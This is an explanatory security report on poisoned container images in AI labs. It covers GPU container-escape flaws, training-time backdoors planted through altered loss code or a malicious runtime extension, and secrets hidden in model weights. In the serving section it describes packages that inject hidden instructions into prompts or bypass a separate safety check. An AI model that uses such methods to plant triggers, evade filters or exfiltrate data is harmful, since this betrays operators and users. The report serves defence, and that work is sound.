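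A lab can close much of this gap by downloading each model once, checking it, and storing it on its own servers under a recorded hash. Containers can then read that copy without access to the public site. Caches need similar care. The vLLM project suggests keeping compiled model code in a shared volume so that later containers start faster. If a malicious container can write to that volume, a clean container may later load malicious code from it. After an incident, the lab should therefore delete the cache along with the image.

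### Does a larger image help an attacker?

One could object that image size doesn't matter to a poisoner. A larger image has more room for accidental flaws, but an attacker needs only one file to run malicious code, and can put it in a 5 MB image as easily as in a 15 GB one.

The objection is right about size, which is a poor guide even to accidental flaws. Zhang and colleagues removed between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities by deleting unused files, but the containers with the most bloat didn't have the most vulnerabilities. Most were in small, general-purpose packages. In an 8.43 GB TensorFlow image, 462 of the 887 reported vulnerabilities were in one package of about 5 MB, which contains the header files needed to compile software against the Linux kernel. Since a container uses the host's kernel, most of those 462 vulnerabilities probably posed no danger to the job. Scanners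 found few flaws in the machine-learning packages, though the researchers couldn't tell whether these were safer or had received less scrutiny.

The number of publishers does matter to a poisoner. Suppose an image depends on n publishers, and each has the same independent chance p of releasing something malicious in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, an invented figure, the result is about 2% for 20 publishers and 18% for 200. Real publishers aren't equally well protected, and one stolen credential can affect several packages, so the formula doesn't predict the risk for a particular image. A lab also avoids a malicious release if it doesn't build or pull an image while that release is available. But the formula shows why adding an obscure Python package can increase risk more than adding another gigabyte of GPU code from NVIDIA, a publisher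 the lab already has to trust.

Deleting unused files therefore helps less against poisoning than one might expect from the bloat figures. It removes malicious code that stays dormant during the test run, but a tool that keeps every file the job opens will also keep a malicious `.pth` file, because Python opens it every time it starts. examplelab would do better to leave unneeded packages out of the build, so that their publishers cannot add files to the image.

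## Can a poisoned image escape its container on a GPU machine?

Code from a poisoned image can escape its container and take over the host machine if the host runs an outdated NVIDIA Container Toolkit, if its GPU driver has a suitable flaw, or if the operators have given the container too much access. The attacker then usually has root access on the host and can read the files and memory of every other container there. They can also disable the host's monitoring software or feed it false data, so defenders can no longer rely on it.

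How much an attacker gains by escaping depends on who shares the machine. On examplelab's nodes, which run one container each, an escape would mainly give the attacker the node's credentials and a way to leave code running on the host after the lab deletes the container. On a rented machine that several customers share, it would also expose the other customers' data and models. *NVIDIAScape*, a report by the cloud-security company Wiz, mentions earlier demonstrations at Replicate and DigitalOcean, where similar flaws gave access to sensitive customer data.

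### What a GPU container needs from the host

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives a GPU container the driver libraries and the device files that programs use to access the GPU. It does this with hooks, programs that the container runtime launches at fixed points in the container's lifecycle. The hooks run on the host with high privileges because an ordinary user can't attach devices or host files to a container.

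The hooks also have to work with the image's file system, for example to find the right directory for a library, so privileged software handles the attacker's files before any program from the image starts. Every container runtime does some setup like this, and other runtimes have had escape flaws too. The Toolkit adds more privileged code that handles the attacker's files.

Processes in a running container send requests to NVIDIA's driver, which is part of the host's kernel. Quarkslab, a French security company, found two bugs in the open-source version of NVIDIA's kernel modules. Unprivileged users can make most types of request to the driver, and an ordinary process could trigger both bugs. Quarkslab demonstrated an exploit that could read and write kernel memory, which generally amounts to control of the machine. Running the container as an ordinary user gives little protection against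 such bugs, and operators can't block all requests to the driver without stopping the training job.

### Race conditions in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

NVIDIA has fixed at least five serious flaws in the Toolkit since 2024. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue of security flaws.

| Flaw | Published | What an attacker could do | Vulnerable Toolkit versions |
|---|---|---|---|
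| CVE-2024-0132 | 2024 | Reach the host's file system from a crafted image | Up to 1.16.1 |
| CVE-2024-0134 | November 2024 | Create files on the host from a crafted image | Before 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Reach the host's file system from a crafted image | Up to 1.17.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | July 2025 | Run code on the host as root from a crafted image | Up to 1.17.7 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | Run code and gain privileges (the entry doesn't mention images) | Up to 1.19.0 |

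CVE-2024-0132 is a race condition in which an attacker can change something after the software checks it but before the software uses it. For example, the Toolkit might check that a path leads to a library inside the container, then attach a different file because the attacker has since redirected the path. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the flaw affected the Toolkit's default configuration.

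CVE-2024-0134 involved symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.17.0 explain that links created while a container was starting could lead outside the container's file system. The vulnerability database GCVE (2024) describes the result as "the creation of unauthorized files on the host".

NVIDIA's first patch for CVE-2024-0132 was incomplete, and the company published the remaining problem as CVE-2025-23359. NVIDIA's entry in GCVE (2025) rates its severity at 8.3 out of 10, on the assumption that the attack is difficult and requires someone other than the attacker to take part, presumably by running the image.

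The second fix removed a Toolkit feature that took CUDA compatibility libraries from the image and placed them where programs look for libraries by default. Some images need these libraries on hosts with older drivers, so NVIDIA warned that some applications might stop working. NVIDIA also added a setting that restores both the old behaviour and the flaw. Defenders should check their hosts for this setting, because an engineer may have turned it on to get rid of a CUDA version error and then forgotten it.

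### CVE-2025-23266: a host program that trusted the image's settings

Wiz reported the next flaw on 17 May 2025 through Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest, and NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July. The flaw was in a hook that sets up the CUDA compatibility libraries. The hook ran as a privileged process on the host, but it inherited environment variables from the image and had the container's file system as its working directory.

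Such variables can change which libraries a program loads, so whoever built the image could make a privileged host process load a library from the image. The attack needed no memory bug or race condition, so it was far more reliable than the earlier ones. It also took effect during setup, before the container's start command ran.

The Open Container Initiative's runtime standard allows a safer design. According to Wiz, one type of hook runs in a clean environment, while the type NVIDIA used inherits the image's environment variables unless the developer prevents it. Any privileged program that prepares a container should set its own environment and load code only from directories the host controls.

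NVIDIA rates the flaw 9.0 ("Critical"). The flaw's entry in GCVE (2025) lists the Toolkit up to 1.17.7 and the GPU Operator up to 25.3.0 as vulnerable. The GPU Operator is NVIDIA's software for installing the driver and the Toolkit on Kubernetes nodes. A copy of NVIDIA's version table on the website of ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1 as the fixed versions. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, which is probably a mistake, since its own instructions for adding the patched Toolkit by hand are for versions "prior to 25.3.1". Administrators can settle this by checking which Toolkit version each node runs.

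In Toolkit versions before 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected only hosts that used CDI (Container Device Interface) mode. CDI is a standard way to tell the runtime which devices and files a container needs. CVE-2024-0132 and CVE-2025-23359 didn't affect this mode, so a team that switched to CDI to avoid them may have exposed itself to CVE-2025-23266.

The hook became a problem outside CDI mode in version 1.17.5, shortly after the February fix removed the old handling of compatibility libraries. NVIDIA probably extended the hook to restore that convenience, in which case one security fix led indirectly to the next flaw.

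Operators who can't upgrade can turn off the compatibility hook through a setting in the Toolkit or the GPU Operator, but containers that need a newer CUDA version than the driver supports may then fail. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-23266* lists no mitigation that meets the company's standards for usability and stability, so by those standards the only option is to upgrade.

### Why a firewall doesn't help

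Wiz argues that internet exposure, which security teams often use to decide which machines to patch first, is irrelevant for CVE-2025-23266 because the victim's own cluster downloads the image containing the attack. An attacker could trick a developer into running the image, tamper with an image repository, or use any service that lets customers run images of their choice. A Huawei Cloud notice also warns that running a malicious image may give the attacker permissions on the host.

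Red Hat accepts the score of 9.0 but rates the flaw "Important" instead of "Critical" because an attacker needs local access with low privileges to exploit it. That argument is sound for an outsider scanning for open servers but much weaker for a poisoned image, because the lab gives the attacker local access by starting the container.

There is little evidence of real attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation as of 18 July 2025, but that was only one day after Wiz published its findings. In October 2026, a statistical model called EPSS estimated the chance of exploitation activity over the following 30 days at about 3%. Attacks inside private clusters may never become public, so neither assessment is much help in judging the risk to a particular lab.

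Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another race condition in the Toolkit, published on 1 July 2026 with a score of 8.5. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives 1.19.1 as the version with the fix, so a host patched only for the 2025 flaws was still vulnerable until it was upgraded again.

### Escapes that need no flaw

Some job files give a container so much access that its code can control the host without exploiting any bug. The most direct case is a mounted Docker socket. Docker's background service runs as root on most machines and accepts commands through a file called a socket. An engineer may mount this socket in a container so a tool can build images or list the other containers. Any code that can use the socket can also use it to start a new container with full access to the host.

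Mounting the socket's directory as read-only doesn't stop a program from connecting to the socket and sending commands. Researchers used this weakness after exploiting one of the Toolkit flaws. According to a news report reproduced in *AWS EKS Security Best Practices*, their escape gave them only read access to the host's files, but they then used the host's sockets to start new privileged containers and got unrestricted access.

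Privileged mode removes most of the limits that separate a container from its host. The container gets access to the host's devices, including its disks, and nearly all of root's privileges. GPU jobs don't normally need this mode because the Toolkit supplies the GPU's device files. Engineers sometimes turn it on anyway when a GPU or a fast network card doesn't appear in the container, and the setting tends to stay in the job file once the job works.

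A mounted host directory can be harmless or as dangerous as privileged mode, depending on the directory. If examplelab mounts a folder that holds only training data, malicious code can reach only that data. If the lab mounts the host's root directory or a folder of scheduled tasks with write access, the code can add a program that the host will later run as root. Even read-only access can expose passwords and keys if the directory contains them.

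An image can't turn on any of these settings itself. Someone has to write them into the job file or the launch command, so a cluster can reject them before the container starts. Kubernetes has a built-in "baseline" security level that operators can turn on to block privileged containers and mounts of host directories or the Docker socket.

They also have to make exceptions for software that manages the host, such as monitoring agents and parts of the GPU Operator. An attacker who poisons one of those images doesn't need to escape, because the container already has control of the host. Security scanners can have this control too. People often run Trivy, whose images attackers have poisoned, with the Docker socket mounted. examplelab should therefore pin these few images by digest and review each update, even if it can't do so for every training image.

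### The NHN Cloud breach

On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud announced that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers to break into its systems in Gwangju. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* that the site has been running since October 2023 and serves around 200 institutions and commercial clients. NHN Cloud said the first intrusion attempt occurred at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November.

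According to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026), the attackers breached containers and installed malware. NHN Cloud also found that some customers' systems on a compromised hypervisor had communicated with outside addresses. A hypervisor is software that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own kernels. The company isolated the nodes involved, disabled the control interface of a compromised management tool and revoked privileges it believed had leaked. It had not confirmed any theft of personal data.

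No one has reported a poisoned image in the NHN Cloud breach. The company hasn't named the driver flaws, although NVIDIA had published five high-severity ones on 30 September. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) notes that NHN Cloud blamed the driver, not the Container Toolkit, and hasn't explained how the attackers got from a container to the hypervisors.

The notice also omits how the attackers first ran code on the machine. Exploiting a driver flaw normally requires already being able to run a program there. The attackers could have rented a container, stolen a customer's password or supplied a poisoned image, and the published facts don't make any of these more likely than the others. For now, the case is evidence that attackers target GPU drivers on shared AI infrastructure, a threat previously explored mainly by researchers.

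### Virtual machines and sandboxes

Wiz concludes that containers aren't a strong security barrier and recommends separating customers with at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization. Operators of GPU clusters have three main options. They can give each tenant (a customer or team) its own virtual machine. They can use Kata Containers, open-source software that starts each pod in a small virtual machine. Or they can use gVisor, a sandbox from Google that handles most of a container's system calls in a separate program, so fewer reach the host's kernel.

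| Option | How the container reaches the GPU | Main costs | What an attacker can still target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine per tenant | The host assigns the machine a whole GPU, or a share of one through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software | GPUs that stand idle when a tenant doesn't need them; a second operating system to maintain | The hypervisor, the host's kernel and the virtual GPU software |
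| Kata Containers | Usually a whole GPU for each pod, with the driver inside the virtual machine | Extra memory, slower starts, more complicated GPU setup | The hypervisor and the host's kernel |
| gVisor | gVisor passes a supported set of requests to the driver on the host | Slower system calls; only certain driver versions work | The host's GPU driver and gVisor itself |

gVisor is the easiest to add to an existing cluster, but it gives the least protection against the kind of flaw that NHN Cloud described. GPU requests still reach the driver on the host, although gVisor refuses the types it doesn't support. With a whole GPU assigned to a virtual machine, the driver runs on that machine's own kernel, so an attacker who exploits the driver controls the virtual machine and still has to break out of it.

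Isolating jobs in virtual machines wastes more GPU capacity when the jobs are small. examplelab's training job uses all eight GPUs in each node, so putting one virtual machine around the whole job wastes little. A company that serves 20 small models from one GPU would waste much more by giving each model its own GPU. It could divide the GPU with NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, but this adds another privileged program. eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* describes a flaw in that software, CVE-2025-33220, through which a malicious virtual machine might compromise the hypervisor.

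Virtual machines also depend on the host's kernel. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reported in October that Paulos Yibelo, of the security firm pwn.ai, had found a flaw in Linux's networking code. A program inside a virtual machine could send specially made packets and receive parts of the host's memory in return. Yibelo demonstrated this on Vercel's live service, which runs each customer's code in a small virtual machine in the cloud.

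Each packet could return about 32 bytes. At an invented rate of 100,000 packets per second, and if no bytes came back twice, reading one gigabyte would take about five minutes:

1,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 32 bytes per packet ÷ 100,000 packets per second ≈ 313 seconds

Host memory can contain passwords and other customers' data, though Vercel said that nobody in its security challenge had read a customer's files or secrets. Yibelo also took full control of a host, but only on test machines built to match Vercel's. The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and have merged a fix. The fix's author describes it as "a defence in depth measure", not a complete solution. There is no sign that criminals used the flaw. An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much of the reasoning behind the discovery, so researchers and attackers may find such flaws more often.

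A virtual machine is still a much better barrier than a container alone, because an attacker needs a second flaw to get out. It doesn't protect anything inside it, so a poisoned training image can still steal the weights it is training. It helps most when examplelab wants to try a stranger's image, because the lab can run the image in a separate virtual machine without the lab's data or credentials and delete the machine afterwards.

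If a poisoned image has run on a node with a vulnerable Toolkit, or in privileged mode, the lab should assume that the attacker had root on the host. Deleting the container isn't enough, so the lab should reinstall the node from a clean source and replace every credential stored there, including those of other jobs that ran on the node during that time.

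## What can a poisoned image do to a training run or a served model?

Code from a poisoned image can copy anything the job can read and alter anything the job produces, without having to escape to the host. In training, the most lasting damage is to the weights, because a tampered model stays tampered after the lab deletes the image. On a serving machine, the code can read users' prompts and change the model's answers, usually until the operators start a clean image with the original weights.

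### What attackers take from a training job

Attackers mostly use poisoned images to steal credentials. On 21 October 2026, attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM as a Python package and a container image. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the security company SafeDep, which found that the malware collected keys for remote logins, credentials for Kubernetes, Docker and the three largest cloud providers, build-pipeline secrets, saved browser passwords and environment variables. On cloud machines, it also requested the machine's own credentials from the provider's metadata service, an internal address that supplies them to programs. A lab that keeps every password out of its containers is therefore still exposed if those containers can reach the metadata service.

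Credentials are also easier to steal unnoticed than a model. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 GB. Sending it over a one-gigabit connection takes about two minutes:

14 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 112 seconds

Stolen passwords take up a few kilobytes. If one of them gives access to the lab's storage, the attacker can download the weights and training data later from another machine. No large transfer then leaves the training container, so the lab would have to look for the theft in the storage service's access logs.

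TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (August 2026) links a leak that affected more than 2,500 organizations to a poisoned security scanner and an earlier LiteLLM breach. In their staged attacks, IBM's testers used stolen credentials to download clients' models. Hawkins notes that a thief can use a stolen model to build a competing product, or study a stolen fraud detector to find transactions it will miss.

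Attackers also steal GPU time, usually to mine cryptocurrency. Suppose a miner used 10% of the capacity of examplelab's 512 GPUs, at an invented price of $2.50 per GPU-hour:

512 GPUs × 0.10 × 24 hours × $2.50 = $3,072 per day

A training team would probably notice if cryptocurrency mining slowed its run. Mining is easier to hide on a serving machine that is mostly idle at night. Attackers can also use computing power at someone else's expense by stealing keys for commercial AI services. Wang (2026) reports in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the intruders searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for such keys.

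### Changing what a model learns

In each training step, the job loads a batch of examples and the model makes predictions. A loss function turns the errors into a single number. The framework then calculates the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change each weight needs, and a program called the optimizer updates the weights.

A poisoned image can change labels as the training job loads them, alter the loss, or edit the weights just before the job saves a checkpoint. It can do all of this without changing the stored dataset or the lab's training script.

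Clumsy tampering produces a visibly bad model. A backdoor is harder to notice because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains a certain trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor might recognize road signs normally but label any sign with a small yellow square as a speed limit sign.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that altered loss code is enough to plant one. Their code makes copies of the training examples during the run, adds the trigger and gives the copies the attacker's labels. It then trains the model on both tasks by combining two losses:

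total loss = a × loss on the normal task + b × loss on the backdoor task

The code adjusts a and b during training so that the model does well on both. The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data or the finished model. The researchers used it to plant backdoors in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trigger was a single pixel in some cases and a physical object in the scene in others. They also made a model switch to a hidden task that violated people's privacy.

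In their scenario, the attacker gets the altered code into the project's source, where a reviewer could find it, although they point out that machine-learning projects often have weak tests. With a poisoned image, the attacker can instead change the copy of PyTorch that calculates the loss and leave the lab's source code alone.

### A malicious extension that watches the training run

Rahaman and colleagues built (A)iSpy, a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models. The extension can read and change gradients and weights before the optimizer uses them. Its backdoor attack also needs a partner outside the lab:

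1. The partner adds an image with a trigger, a false label and a faint noise pattern to a public dataset that the lab uses.
2. The extension compares every incoming image with the noise pattern. Because the pattern covers the whole image, the extension can still recognize it after routine cropping and colour changes.
3. When it finds a match, the extension removes the noise but keeps the trigger, so the model learns to respond to the trigger alone.
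4. It then inserts the image into 200 further batches and multiplies the resulting gradients by five.

The researchers tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with two existing triggers, a white square and a barely visible warping of the image. The table gives the share of triggered test images that the model put in the attacker's chosen class after training with a single poisoned image.

| Dataset | White square, no extension | White square, with extension | Warping, no extension | Warping, with extension |
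|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two percentage points. Two tools for detecting poisoned training data also missed the single image, although both had found at least 80% of the poisoned images when these made up 5% of the dataset.

The paper's explanation of the numbers probably contains a mistake. It treats one image as 0.02% of the data, which 200 repeats and a fivefold gradient would raise to an effective 20%. But CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one image is 0.002% and the effective share would be 2%. The success rates may well be right, because the extension can increase the number of repeats, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know the actual number.

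An attacker who controls the whole image may not need a partner, since they could include the poisoned examples in the image or generate them during training as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did. Some of the extension's simpler attacks, such as sabotaging the training run or changing labels for one group of people, don't require a partner either.

In another experiment, (A)iSpy hid the lab's training settings in the finished weights. It encoded five settings, such as the learning rate and batch size, in 14 bits and spread each bit over 1,024 weights. An accomplice who downloaded the published model could read them. The researchers recovered every bit in all 57 runs, using language models of up to 7 billion weights. The message survived 200 more passes through clean training data, as well as the removal of half the weights.

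The researchers argue that the stolen settings could save a competitor weeks of GPU time. That probably exaggerates the benefit, because they compared the best settings with randomly chosen ones, and a competent competitor would start with better guesses. The method itself may be more worrying than the stolen settings, because it would let data leave a cluster with no outbound network access, as long as the lab publishes the model. If it worked across all the weights of a 7-billion-weight model, it could hold roughly 850 kilobytes, enough for thousands of passwords, but nobody has tested it at that scale.

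### Reading prompts and changing answers

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the server, but the serving software needs the plain text to process it. Code from a poisoned image can therefore record prompts and answers without breaking any encryption.

The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 compromised this kind of software. Many companies run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that passes requests from their applications to several AI providers. It handles every prompt and stores the company's keys for those providers. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), published on the day of the attack, confirmed that the malware stole provider keys. According to LiteLLM, the malware also loaded tools for running code remotely. The attackers could probably have used these tools to read prompts, but no published account reports that they did.

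Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025), in *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, describe how one malicious Python package could interfere with a served model without opening network connections or making suspicious system calls. Python packages in the same process share memory, so one package can replace functions in another. The researchers give short code examples of several attacks:

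- **Changing answers:** The package replaces the model's prediction function. If a few pixels have secret values, the new function returns the attacker's answer. The weights don't change, so inspecting them won't help.
- **Adding hidden instructions:** The package adds text to a prompt just before the software converts it to numbers. A filter that checked the user's original prompt never sees the addition.
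- **Bypassing a safety check:** If the service sends prompts to a separate program for checking, the package can block the request or send a harmless prompt instead.
- **Leaking weights:** The package hides pieces of the model in its own outputs. A 256 × 256 colour image can carry 24 KB in the last bit of each colour value, although saving it as a JPEG would normally destroy the hidden data.

In another example, a malicious package weakens a model by changing how the software shrinks images. A safe method averages all the pixels in each area, while a faster one keeps only one of them. The package makes the setting for the safe method select the faster one, so the engineer's code still looks correct. When the faster method shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 picture to 256 × 256, the model receives only one pixel in 16. An attacker can choose those pixels so that a person sees a dog in the full picture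 but the model receives an image of a cat.

These examples show that such attacks are possible, but Gao and colleagues didn't measure how often the attacks succeed or how much they reduce a model's robustness. They measured features of the projects that develop machine-learning software. Hugging Face's Transformers library had 305 direct and indirect dependencies, compared with 14 for the popular web package requests. The researchers also used language models to classify 549,635 issues and proposed code changes from 50 popular machine-learning projects. Only 1.4% of those from PyTorch and 0.9% of those from Keras touched on supply-chain safeguards. The shares were similarly low for popular Linux projects, so this neglect isn't specific to machine learning.

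A malicious package can also defeat integrity checks that run in the same Python process, so the researchers recommend examining every dependency's source code for attempts to change other packages. Operators can also move the prompt filter to a separate gateway that requests must pass through before they reach the model server. Code in the model server's image then can't skip the filter, but it can still add instructions after the filter has run, so answers also need to be checked outside the server.

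A poisoned image can also load weights other than those the operators selected. The approved file stays intact in storage, so its hash still matches. Operators can check for a swap by sending fixed prompts from outside and comparing the answers with those of a trusted copy. This would catch a completely different model but could easily miss one that behaves differently only when a trigger appears.

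### Real attacks and laboratory results

| Effect | Real incidents | Experiments and staged attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials | Several, including the LiteLLM images | IBM's staged attacks |
| Theft of GPU time | Yes, mostly through cryptomining images | Not needed to establish the threat |
| Theft of data | Yes, including the leak TechRadar linked to a poisoned scanner | IBM's staged attacks |
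| Theft of weights | No public case traced to a poisoned image | IBM's staged attacks |
| Sabotage of training | One reported insider case, without a poisoned image | (A)iSpy |
| Backdoor planted by training software | No public case | Blind Backdoors and (A)iSpy |
| Changed answers or disabled safety checks | No public case traced to a poisoned image | Code examples by Gao and colleagues |

In the insider case, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for sabotaging an AI project. Gao and colleagues cite it as an example of a supply-chain compromise. The case shows that someone with access had a motive to interfere with training, but it provides little evidence about whether outsiders would use a poisoned image to do so.

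Credential theft may dominate the public record partly because it is easier to discover. Stolen passwords lead to strange logins and cryptominers lead to high bills, but a good backdoor produces no symptoms until someone uses it. The larger reason is probably profit, since an attacker can use or sell a cloud password the same day, while a backdoor is useful only if the lab deploys the model and the attacker has a use for the trigger. Stolen credentials are the more urgent concern for most labs, but a lab whose models control money, vehicles or access to buildings has more reason to worry about backdoors.

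### Credentials and cached copies

A lab that learns it has run a poisoned image should stop the affected containers and record the image's digest and logs for the investigation. It should then revoke the credentials, working from a machine that never ran the image.

Anyone who runs a poisoned image has to replace more than the passwords listed in the job file. After an attack on LiteLLM's Python package in March 2026, CircleCI's *Reminder* told customers to replace build-pipeline tokens, cloud credentials, API keys, remote-login keys, database passwords and anything supplied through environment variables. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected in March, but it was malicious in the October attack, so its users had to replace their credentials too.

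Failing to revoke a single exposed key can undo the clean-up. In May 2026, a LiteLLM employee accidentally published a file containing a master key. According to Wang, the team noticed quickly and decided to revoke the exposed keys but never revoked that one. Attackers used it on 10 October to begin the intrusion that produced the malicious release. Afterwards, LiteLLM revoked every token for every internal system, even though its investigators believed they had identified the ones the attackers could have reached. This is a lot of work but sensible, because a list of stolen credentials can be wrong if the logs behind it are incomplete.

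Copies of a malicious image can also remain on nodes after its tags are fixed. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the malicious images appeared at 11:46 UTC. By 14:20, LiteLLM had removed the affected tags or pointed them to clean images. A node that pulled "latest" between those times could still have the malicious copy.

Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026) gives advice for a similar case, in which attackers overwrote images of a security scanner. It tells users to delete images with the malicious digests from local caches, build machines, mirrors and pull-through registries, which are local servers that keep copies of images from a public registry. It then tells them to pull the replacement by digest and search their network logs for connections to the attackers' server. A match is strong evidence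 of theft, but finding none doesn't prove a lab is safe, especially if its logs are incomplete.

examplelab would also have to check images it built on top of the poisoned one. Their digests differ from the published malicious digest, but they contain the same malicious layers, so the lab should search for the layer digests too.

### Which checkpoints and models to distrust

Every checkpoint that a training job wrote while the poisoned image was running is suspect, even if only some of the machines ran it. In the usual form of multi-GPU training, the workers average their gradients at each step and then all make the same update. If three of eight nodes had pulled the poisoned image, their gradients would have affected the weights on all eight.

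Models that the lab derived from those checkpoints are also suspect, including fine-tuned versions, compressed copies and smaller models trained to imitate the suspect model's answers. A smaller model may not inherit the backdoor, since ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger, but the lab can't assume so. It needs a record of which checkpoint each model came from to know which models to withdraw.

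If the poisoned image only served a model and couldn't write to the weights file, the lab can usually keep the model. It should check the file's hash against one stored elsewhere and load the file in a clean container. Any answers the lab saved from the poisoned server are still suspect, which matters most if it planned to train another model on them.

### Why a clean test score doesn't clear a model

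A standard test measures a model's accuracy on ordinary examples, which a backdoor is designed not to affect. Test sets usually contain no examples with the backdoor's trigger. If a share q of the examples does contain it, the backdoor can lower the score by at most q. One such example in a test set of 10,000 can therefore lower accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

A backdoor can lower a model's accuracy by less than the normal variation between training runs. In one of the (A)iSpy experiments on CIFAR-10, clean models averaged 91.3% and backdoored ones 90.8%, while repeated runs varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points. These scores were measured after fine-pruning, a defence that removes parts of the network that ordinary input images barely activate and then briefly retrains the model. The trigger still worked on the backdoored models 97.9% of the time.

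Running the test in a clean image keeps the malicious code from faking the score, but doesn't make the test sensitive to unknown triggers.

Tools that detect backdoors are worth trying, since (A)iSpy acknowledges that its method doesn't hide the crude white-square trigger from them. A positive result is a good reason to discard the model, but a negative result is weak evidence that the model is clean. One of these tools gave clean models and models with the warping trigger almost the same score.

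Further training on clean data doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In a version of (A)iSpy that taught language models secret answers to certain questions, the answers remained after five passes through clean data and had only begun to fade by the tenth.

### Retraining from an earlier checkpoint

The safest remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the poisoned image first ran and repeat the training from there. The lab needs to date that first run using the digests of the images each node ran, not the tag in the job file.

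An old date on a checkpoint doesn't prove that the file is clean. If the job could overwrite earlier checkpoints, the malicious code could have altered them and reset their dates. To verify a checkpoint, the lab needs a hash recorded on a separate system when the checkpoint was saved, or storage that prevents changes to existing files. It should check the training data the same way if the container had write access to it. A checkpoint also contains the optimizer's state and the run's position in the dataset, and the lab has to restore both to resume properly.

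Suppose examplelab's training run lasted 21 days, the poisoned image arrived on day 9 and the last trustworthy checkpoint dates from the end of day 8. The lab has to repeat 13 days:

13 days × 24 hours × 512 GPUs = 159,744 GPU-hours

At the hypothetical price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that costs about $399,000. Restarting from scratch would cost about $645,000, so one reliable old checkpoint saves nearly $250,000, far more than it costs to keep several protected checkpoints.

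Retraining won't show whether the original model had a backdoor, because two untampered runs can end with different weights. GPUs may add numbers in a different order, and the small rounding differences grow over time. Rahaman and colleagues suggest a more limited check, in which a lab repeats a sample of training steps on an independent system and compares the results. examplelab could do this with its saved checkpoints, allowing for small numerical differences. A large mismatch would be good evidence of tampering, but the check can miss malicious code that acted only during steps outside the sample.

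## How do attackers get people to run images they publish themselves?

The simplest way to distribute a poisoned image is to upload it to a public registry from a free account. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything, but somebody has to choose the image, so attackers imitate names people already trust or use names that match what people search for.

### Mistyped and misleading names

A full image name contains the registry's address, the publisher's account name and the image's own name. If an engineer mistypes the account name, entering "examplelb/train" instead of "examplelab/train", and an attacker has registered the misspelled account and uploaded an image called "train", Docker downloads the attacker's image without a warning. A typo in the image's own name is fairly harmless because only the publisher can upload images to the publisher's account.

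In *Exploring the Unchartered Space of Container Registry Typosquatting*, Liu, Gao and colleagues tested how often people mistype a publisher's name when pulling an image. They chose ten Docker Hub publishers with popular images and registered 100 account names, each one typing error away from a real one. They uploaded 4,787 copies of a harmless Ubuntu image to these accounts, using the publishers' own image names. Each copy contained a message telling users about the typo. Over 210 days, the copies received 40,009 pulls, an average of about eight each.

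Some of those pulls could have come from programs that crawl the registry. As a control, the researchers uploaded 40 images under account names that were random or differed from the real ones by three to five characters. These images averaged about 0.55 pulls in 100 days, compared with 3.57 for those under near-identical names. Typing errors therefore probably explain most of the pulls, although not every pull came from a different person. One image received 278 pulls in a single day, perhaps because somebody's script contained the misspelled name. On day 105, Docker Hub removed the accounts that imitated one of the ten publishers but left the others in place.

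Omitting the registry's address causes a similar problem. If a company keeps its images in a private registry and an engineer leaves out the address, Docker looks on Docker Hub, where a stranger may own the same account name. Job files should therefore include the full address.

Registries can make lookalike accounts harder to obtain. Amazon, for example, identifies customers of its private registry by random 12-digit numbers. When Liu, Gao and colleagues created 20,000 Amazon accounts, no two numbers were a single typing error apart. They also built a tool that compares a requested name with similar ones and asks the user to confirm the choice before downloading the image.

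A similar name doesn't prove bad intent. The same researchers found 75,312 pairs of Docker Hub account names that differed by one edit, many of them surely coincidences. *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories* (2025) reports 191 such pairs among the Docker Hub image names it examined, but it doesn't establish the owners' intentions either.

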